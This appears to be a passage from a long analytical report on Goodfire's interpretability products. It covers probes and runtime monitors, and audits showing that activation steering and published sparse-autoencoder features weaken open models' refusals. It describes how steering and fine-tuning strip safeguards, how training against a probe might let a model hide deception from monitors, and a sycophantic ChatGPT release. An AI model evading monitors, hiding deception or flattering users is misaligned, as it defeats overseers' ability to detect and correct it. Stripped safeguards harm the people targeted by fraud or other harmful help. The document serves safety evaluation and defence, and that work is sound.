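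To see how training affected the probe, Goodfire ran a fixed set of the original model's attempts through the new model after every tenth training update. In some cases the probe became less reliable, as critics had predicted. But a new probe trained on the updated activations scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every check, where 1 is perfect, so a simple probe could still detect the information.

This weakens the objection but does not answer it. Training a new probe requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which are easy to get when cheating means opening a particular file. A developer who suspects hidden deception may have none. The test also used text from the original model, so it shows only that the new model still distinguishes old examples of cheating from honest attempts, not that a new probe would catch a form of cheating the model developed during training to escape the old probe.

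Thomas Fel, a co-author, told Booth that more sophisticated statistical tools could recover signals when a new probe fails. He also expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. The models in the experiments were about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. A larger model might also have more ways to represent the same plan.

McGrath also proposes keeping some interpretability methods out of training and using them only to test the trained model. SAEs, transcoders and other fast tools would guide training, while slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, would test the result. This would largely preserve the plan of Anthropic's Dario Amodei to use interpretability as an independent test of models. McGrath admits that the separation might be incomplete because many of the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.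 He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the November technique "could be a breakthrough", though its use would depend partly on whether the improvement was worth the human effort of finding and interpreting the right internal patterns. McGrath thought it could become one of the biggest advances in alignment technology so far if Goodfire could scale it up and overcome any loss of monitoring.

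Goodfire has shown that training on an internal signal does not always destroy that signal, at least in small models and for faults that researchers can already recognise. The concern with deception is faults they can't recognise. Until someone tests that case, a developer who trains against a probe should keep other monitors that are not used in training, and should disclose which signals it trained on. Alibaba's penalty on Chinese-language features was a safer use of this method because anyone could check the output for Chinese characters.

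### Silico

On 30 April 2026, the day Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, Goodfire launched Silico, a platform for organisations that train or fine-tune models. Goodfire says it includes a shared workspace for training and debugging, and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Customers can look for predictions based on accidental patterns in the data, check the model's internal representations for signs of poor training, and change the data or training objective in response. Silico is meant to work on scientific models as well as chatbots.

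It might suit cases like the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that OpenAI's testers had felt something was "off" before the release. Goodfire argues that with better debugging tools, the testers might have traced that impression to a specific change in the model and found its cause. This is hypothetical, but earlier tests of SAEs give it some support, since their clearest advantage was in finding problems that nobody had thought to look for.

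Goodfire also sells Silico as a way to improve models' performance. It says the internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable", and promises better predictions and more learning from less data. Its product page gives no measurements to support these claims. Customers could use the same feature scores to remove a dangerous behavior or to teach a model a profitable skill faster, and Goodfire would earn money from both uses.

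### The Baseten monitor

Products that monitor a model while it runs are easier to judge, because an operator can count what they catch. On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire staff described lightweight probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that check individual tokens as a model generates them. Anthropic already uses probes this way on its own models, according to Booth. In October 2026, Goodfire began offering a monitor through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses.

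Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, flags 10% of safe ones and costs 3 cents a session, while a language model that reads the whole session costs 15 cents. (These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not results for Goodfire's product.)

How useful such a monitor is depends on how common bad sessions are. If p is the share of sessions that are bad, the share of alarms that are correct is

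0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

If 10% of sessions were bad, half of the alarms would be correct, but if 1% were bad, only about 8% would be. A business with 100,000 sessions, 1,000 of them bad, would catch 900 of the bad sessions and miss 100, but it would also flag 9,900 safe ones. Automatically blocking every flagged session would annoy many users.

A business could instead send only the flagged sessions to the more expensive reviewer. At the same prices, with 1% of sessions bad, this would cost an average of about 4.6 cents a session, less than a third of the cost of reviewing everything. The second check would remove many false alarms but could not catch the 10% of bad sessions that the monitor missed.

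To judge a real monitor's accuracy, a buyer would need to know how many bad sessions the test included, how sessions were labeled as bad, and whether the test sessions resembled those used to build the monitor, as the REINS gate's test prompts resembled the ones used to build it. Each of these could change the result considerably. A fair test would also compare the monitor with an ordinary probe, which customers can train themselves on any open-weight model. If the probe did as well, customers would mainly be paying for labels, engineering and convenience.

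The monitor's buyers usually won't have trained the model themselves. If the model's developer trained it against a similar internal signal, the monitor might miss behaviour that it would have detected in an earlier version of the model, and the buyer would have no easy way to know.

### Who can buy, and what stays public

Goodfire's customers have become a narrower group. Goodfire says it engages "deeply and selectively" with teams that build frontier or high-stakes systems, and organisations must request access to Silico. The Cognitive Revolution describes a research agent priced at $1,000 a month. A small company could afford that, but it would still need approval and a model to work on. An independent auditor may not have access to the model it needs to examine.

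Goodfire previously gave away more of what people needed to do interpretability work themselves. Besides the Llama dictionaries behind Ember, it published two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* called them the first public SAEs for a model of that size. Booth reports that the company still publishes its research freely, including Cammarata's essay on neurons, but it rents out its tools. Eric Ho, the chief executive, told him that "the more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform".

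Going by Ho's remark, Goodfire has a commercial reason to keep publishing ideas, but not necessarily to release working software or trained tools. The essay on intentional design fits that pattern. It explains the goal and the gradient scores but not the algorithms that supposedly make selective learning work. Outside researchers can therefore debate the method but can't test those algorithms, which matter most to the argument.

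Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. Its *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* gives the company's mission as solving the technical alignment problem for powerful AI. McGrath also says the company is not trying to build a self-improving superintelligence. These commitments may influence which customers Goodfire accepts, but outsiders can't tell from them what those customers do with the tools.

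Selling to developers can also bring interpretability to models whose weights are private. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire and three other organisations examine its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training for debugging and alignment. Volunteers can't do this with SAEs made for open models, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its most capable models.

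OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, so the arrangement falls short of a public audit, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the programme as a whole in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms did not meet Sam Altman's promise of access like an employee's.

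Goodfire also has more at stake than an ordinary auditor. OpenAI had considered buying it that summer for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which cites The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and served several developers. Independence gives Goodfire a reason to protect its reputation for honest findings, but it also hopes to sell to OpenAI and so has a reason not to embarrass it. Its published reports will therefore deserve the same scrutiny as its product claims.

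### Science and medicine

Goodfire's second line of business is extracting knowledge from scientific models, which could benefit people who never use its products. In the strongest example, Goodfire studied a model that the company Prima Mente trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) and reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, measurable signs that could help detect it. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

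The finding is specific and public, so other scientists can test it. It is promising, but patients will benefit only if the biomarkers work in new groups of people and improve on existing tests. The funding announcement reports no trial of this kind.

The evidence from other partners is weaker. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, said in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) that Goodfire's tools had helped extract "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model, but he didn't name any. Goodfire also lists the Mayo Clinic as a partner without describing a result. A customer's praise in a funding announcement doesn't establish a public benefit, though these collaborations may well produce some.

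Training on internal signals may also have medical uses. Booth reports that in early tests, the November technique discouraged medical-image models from relying on misleading clues. For example, a model might learn to recognise the scanner used at a hospital with many sick patients instead of the disease. Hospitals could test the model on scans from places not represented in its training data, which would check for improvement without relying on a probe.

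## 2025 and 2026: effects on the safeguards of open models

Goodfire's newer products are for developers, who can add monitors and filters around a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave those out, so the main protection is the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found that this tendency is easy to disable in open chat models by altering the model's internals.

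Public dictionaries and steering tools could weaken the safeguards of open models in two ways. Attackers might use them to remove safeguards deliberately, or ordinary users might steer a model for a harmless purpose and weaken its refusals by accident. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 give good evidence of accidental weakening, but much less reason to think that attackers need the tools.

### Steering towards unrelated traits

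In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six open chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, one from Meta's Llama 2 and one from Google's first Gemma series. The team steered each model towards opinions and personality traits with no obvious connection to refusal. It then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was safe, harmful or incomprehensible.

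In the paper's opening example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of the harmful requests before steering and 42% after. Adding a jailbreak template raised compliance to 80%.

That example is far from typical. Without a template, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for that model was about three points. The table gives the average size of the change, whether up or down, across all traits and steering strengths.

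| Model in the audit by Li and colleagues | Harmful request alone | With the first template | With the second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 points | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
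| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points |

With 100 requests, a three-point change amounts to three answers. Combining steering with a jailbreak produced larger changes, mostly in the larger Qwen models. Depending on the trait, steering raised a jailbreak's success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. A company that tested its steered model only on plainly worded requests could therefore conclude that steering had done almost no harm, even if it had made the model much easier to jailbreak.

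The overlap between a trait's steering direction and the direction associated with refusal was a better guide to the trait's effect than its name, which was a poor one. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much different traits changed the success of one template, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the overlap from their steering vectors. This reduced the effect on safety by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap helps predict the damage but explains only part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers of the model recreate the part they removed.

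### Steering for convenience

Companies have more practical reasons to steer a model than giving it a personality. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who wants fewer needless refusals, or wants answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. In this setup, users can send the steered model prompts but can't see or change the steering.

Both kinds of steering worked as intended on the three models tested, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Steering against needless refusals cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and steering towards JSON raised the share of its answers in valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The team then sent each model 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Steering against needless refusals raised Llama 3's compliance from 2% to 38.5%, and steering towards JSON raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

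The first result is not very surprising, because the steering was meant to reduce refusals and applied to every prompt. It was still a poor trade-off, because Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering. Steering could therefore reduce those refusals by at most two percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 36.5 points.

A developer could easily miss the increase in harmful answers, because most users ask for nothing harmful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and the test results carry over to real traffic. Steering would then prevent about 198 needless refusals and cause about 37 more harmful answers. User satisfaction would probably rise, and no one would notice the additional harmful answers without checking for them.

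The JSON result is more worrying because a file format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues think it occurs because whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. They measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each token and found the largest changes at the start. An answer that begins as JSON is less likely to become a refusal.

They also report that steering made the activations for many harmful prompts look more like those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side. Such plots distort distances, so the percentage is only a rough indication.

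Steering also made automated jailbreaks more successful. One attack succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama 2 without steering, 95% with steering against refusals, and about 89% with steering towards JSON. Two weaker attacks, tested on 50 requests each, also succeeded more often with steering. But JSON steering raised their success rates by only four and six points, or two and three requests, which could easily be due to chance.

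All three models came out in 2023 or early 2024, and the safeguards of newer models may be harder to disrupt. The audit by Li and colleagues gives no sign that size alone protects a model, since the larger Qwen models changed more than the smallest one.

### Ordinary SAE features

Both audits used ordinary steering vectors, without a feature dictionary. The test most relevant to published dictionaries is *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), which used the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that Goodfire released in January 2025.

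The team took 1,000 features from that SAE and steered the model with each one on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. Another language model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe. Human reviewers found that 94% of the answers it marked as harmful were harmful. The chosen steering strength lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one point, so the model still worked normally.

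On average, the model complied 4.6% of the time, giving about 4,600 harmful answers in 100,000 attempts. Of the 1,000 features, 817 unlocked at least one request. The number that unlocked five or more is 353 in the text but 668 in a caption. The most harmful features had innocent labels about things like grammar and style. The worst feature unlocked 35 of the 100 requests.

Steering the same model in 1,000 random directions, which requires no dictionary, labels or research, also produced a compliance rate of 4.6%. In this test, therefore, the SAE did not make steering more dangerous.

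The comparison was not exact, because the team applied the features and the random directions at different points in the model. When the team matched the conditions, using a single harmful request, features produced harmful answers one to four percentage points more often than random directions. This small difference would matter to a company that steers a model for millions of users, but not to an attacker, who would want something that works most of the time.

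A later study shows that measured refusal rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a failure to refuse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents SAEs for Qwen3 chat models, tested steering with a feature chosen to strengthen refusal and, for comparison, with a random feature. On one set of unsafe prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 68.5% without steering but only 2.3% when steered with the random feature.

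The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so meaningless text would count as a failure to refuse, even though it is of little use to an attacker. They also say that the random feature disrupted the model's behaviour indiscriminately. The result may therefore overstate how many features destroy a model's safeguards. Korznikov and colleagues excluded nonsense and found far less harm, although they used another model and a different steering strength.

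Steering with the feature chosen to strengthen refusal raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts to 95%, but it also raised the rate for safe prompts from 3% to 52%. Earlier attempts to make models refuse by steering had the same drawback.

### What attackers could already do

A published dictionary is useful to an attacker only if it works better than other methods, and the obvious alternative is fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples undid a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them by accident. They also cite a 2025 study in which training on pairs of better and worse answers sometimes made a model less safe, even when the aim was to teach it to refuse.

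The fine-tuning results appeared months before Bloom released his dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and the 2024 work on refusal didn't use an SAE. Neither of these well-known ways of removing safeguards needed a released dictionary, so withholding Gemma Scope or Goodfire's SAEs would not have prevented them.

Fine-tuning also has a practical advantage over steering. It produces an ordinary model that its maker can share and others can use without any knowledge of interpretability, while steering normally requires software that changes the activations every time the model runs.

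In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that steering could produce more harmful answers than a fine-tuned model, although the fine-tuned model wasn't trained specifically to comply with harmful requests. Their result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning always does more damage than steering, but it isn't evidence about dictionaries.

The safety audit *Breaking Bad* gives a better idea of how much worse a dictionary could make things. It deliberately steered several open models towards unsafe behaviour with two methods that don't depend on an SAE. The more effective method drew unsafe answers from a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B up to 91% of the time, and the other up to 83%.

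Goodfire's larger dictionary is for this same model. The rate of unsafe answers to those requests was already 91%, so even a perfect dictionary could have raised it by at most nine percentage points. The researchers got this rate by searching for the best settings, so a casual user would probably do worse, and a good dictionary might save such a user some effort. But that user could also fine-tune the model or download a version that someone else has modified.

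A dictionary could still be useful to an attacker if it did less damage to the model's other abilities. This is plausible in principle, because a well-chosen feature might affect refusal and little else. AxBench's score penalised such damage, and its results show no sign of this advantage. However, AxBench didn't test refusal.

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026) compares SAE features with ordinary refusal steering under two matched controls to test whether features give cleaner control. According to the paper, an SAE result means little if the comparison method is arbitrary or its strength is not matched. Much of the earlier evidence does not meet this standard, including the comparison between features and random directions on the full set of requests.

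Withholding a dictionary would also be a weak barrier, since people can train their own. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs in about a week on one chip. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) describes an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with about 65,000 features, trained on 77 million activations, about a hundredth of the eight billion that Google DeepMind collected at a single place in a Gemma model. Such a dictionary may be less complete than a laboratory's, but an attacker interested in one behaviour doesn't need a complete one.

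For the models tested so far, I estimate that ordinary features chosen at random add between zero and about four points of harmful compliance over random directions. Features chosen on purpose could add at most nine points on Llama 3.3 70B, and may well add none.

This estimate could become outdated. Morise steered Gemma 2 9B with combinations of up to 100 Gemma Scope features and outperformed prompting on five of seven question types, whereas single features had done much worse than prompting in AxBench. The task was harmless and quite different from AxBench's, but the result suggests that people are getting better at using existing dictionaries. Morise also warns that someone could reverse a direction meant to make a model safer.

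The estimate may also be too low for models that resist the simpler methods. In *Breaking Bad*, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B resisted both kinds of steering. A detailed dictionary might help someone find a weakness in it that cruder methods had missed, or might equally help OpenAI's testers find that weakness first. The result for Llama provides little evidence about either possibility.

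### Licences and withheld features

Publishers have tried to limit misuse by using licences and filters and by removing features. The table compares the terms of the main releases. Goodfire appears twice because it offered both downloadable files and a hosted service.

| Release | Terms of use | Who can get it | What the publisher can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Permissive Creative Commons licence; the Gemma models have a separate licence | Anyone can download the files | Legal action over a breach; no control over private use |
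| circuit-tracer | Open-source code | Anyone can download it | Almost nothing once a user has a copy |
| Neuronpedia | Open-source code; separate terms for the website | Anyone can browse; heavy use and some functions require a request | Limits on use of the website, but not of private copies |
| Goodfire's Llama dictionaries | Meta's licence for the matching Llama model | Anyone who accepts the licence | Legal action over a breach; no control over private use |
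| Goodfire's Ember, until February 2026 | Goodfire's own rules, with some features removed | Customers of the hosted service | Filters on prompts and answers, and the power to cut off a customer |
| Qwen-Scope | Terms that forbid harmful uses | Anyone can download the files | Legal action over a breach; no control over private use |

A permissive licence on a dictionary permits less than it seems to. Gemma Scope is of little use without a Gemma model, and the model's own licence prohibits certain uses. A person who steers Gemma into helping with a crime probably breaks that licence, whatever the dictionary's licence allows. Alibaba's ban on harmful uses of Qwen-Scope may therefore change little in practice.

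These terms are unlikely to stop an attacker. To enforce a licence, a publisher must learn of the breach and identify the person responsible, and it can do neither when an individual runs a model at home. Licences have more influence over companies, which have lawyers and reputations, and over websites that host modified models and can take them down.

A broad ban on harmful use can also discourage safety researchers while criminals ignore it. Every audit in this section involved making a model comply with harmful requests, and a university lawyer might hesitate to approve such work under a vaguely worded ban. A ban that clearly exempts safety research avoids much of this problem.

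In addition to licensing, Goodfire filtered Ember's prompts and answers and removed harmful features. Under its December 2024 safety policy, safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features, and the company considered each application individually.

In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, the features that did most to weaken refusal looked harmless and would have passed a review based on labels. The results suggest that harmful behaviour often doesn't come from features with harmful labels, which weakens the case for removing features by topic.

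Korznikov and colleagues also tried one of these features on Ember itself, using its default settings. The steered model gave harmful answers to the requests they show in the paper, in one case after saying it would not. Goodfire's filters evidently didn't stop those answers. The researchers chose a feature they already knew was effective, so their examples don't show how often the filters fail.

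Goodfire's service could also help to find such failures. The policy mentions a project with the AI safety company Haize Labs that used feature steering to look for weaknesses in models. Removing features makes this testing harder, which is presumably why researchers could ask for them back.

Goodfire's controls also applied only to its own service, and other sites could offer the published dictionaries on their own terms. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page let visitors browse the larger dictionary, but at first they had to ask the site's team before running the model on their own text.

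That restriction lasted until late 2025, when Neuronpedia added functions for finding which features a user's own prompt activates. It said it added them "by popular demand" and noted that they had arrived in time for researchers to answer reviewers at a machine-learning conference, which suggests that the demand came largely from academics. The change also shows how little a publisher controls after release, since Goodfire's filters didn't affect what Neuronpedia chose to offer.

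### Testing steered models

The simplest remedy is to test a model as it will run. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. The developer would test the model with and without it, include automated jailbreaks, and repeat the tests whenever the vector or its strength changes. This would have caught most of the problems the audits found, because each was large enough to show up in a few hundred requests.

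A small test can miss a great deal, however. If steering unlocks a share p of harmful requests, the chance that n independent test requests reveal nothing is

chance of missing the problem = (1 − p)ⁿ

If steering makes a model comply with 4.6% of harmful requests, the rate Korznikov and colleagues found, a test of ten requests would miss the problem 62% of the time, a test of 50 about 10% of the time, and a test of 100 less than 1% of the time. If the rate were only 1%, a test of 100 would miss the problem more than a third of the time, and a test of 400 about 2% of the time.

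The test requests must also cover different kinds of harm, because a developer who tested only for weapons would learn little about scams. With random steering, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 13% of requests involving fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content. A feature that made the model comply with requests in one category was only weakly likely to do so in another.

Developers may also be able to steer more carefully. Xiong and colleagues built a steering vector from both harmful and harmless examples, aiming to reduce needless refusals without encouraging the model to answer everything. Early results were better than with the original vector, but they call the study preliminary. The gates described earlier, which steer only when a detector fires, can also limit the damage.

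Testing helps responsible operators avoid accidents. It does nothing about someone who wants the safeguards gone.

### Checking shared vectors

People can share steering vectors as small files, as they do dictionaries. Researchers have shown that someone can tamper with a shared vector so that it weakens a model's safeguards. A quick way to screen these files would help the sites that host them.

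Overlap with refusal predicted the effects well in the audit by Li and colleagues, but Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful SAE features and a known refusal direction. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different kinds of direction and the strong prediction came from tests with a jailbreak template. Together they mean that high overlap is a useful warning, but features with low overlap can still be harmful.

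A host would therefore need to run the model with each vector and examine its answers. This is practical for a few hundred popular vectors but not for every feature in a dictionary. Goodfire's smaller SAE has tens of thousands of features, so testing each on 100 requests would require millions of answers for one model at one steering strength. It makes more sense to test the few features that a company intends to use.

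### Keeping control through hosting

An operator that hosts a model can also filter its answers with a separate model. Steering the main model doesn't affect this filter if it reads only the text. A probe takes less compute but needs more care, because it reads the activations that steering changes. If steering makes the activations for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones, a probe placed after that point may miss them. Placing the probe before the steering takes effect, or running it on an unsteered copy of the model, should avoid this.

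For open-weight models, these controls cover only the hosted service. Hosting matters far more for closed models, whose users normally have no access to activations. If the developer of a closed frontier model sold feature steering to the public, it would give attackers a new option. The added risk could be much larger than for Llama, and the developer would need considerably better filters than the ones that failed in Ember.

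### Safeguards that survive modification

The most ambitious remedy is to build safeguards that still work after a user has changed the model. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training models to withstand steering, and the result for GPT-oss-120B in the *Breaking Bad* tests indicates that some models already resist it much better than others. It would be useful to know what in the model's design or training was responsible.

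A safeguard that resists steering gives little protection if fine-tuning can still remove it, because an attacker will use whichever method is easiest. A developer would need to test a supposedly durable safeguard against both methods, with testers who have enough time and computing power to make a serious attempt.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing the refusals exposes less. This could work for a narrow technical subject, but it would make the model less useful to legitimate scientists. A determined user could also try to teach the model the missing material. Another option is to remove the knowledge after training, but SAE features did this less well than existing methods in the bioweapons study.

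Neither approach would do much about fraud, the category in which random steering most often broke Llama's refusals. Writing a convincing scam email takes general writing ability rather than rare knowledge, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model.
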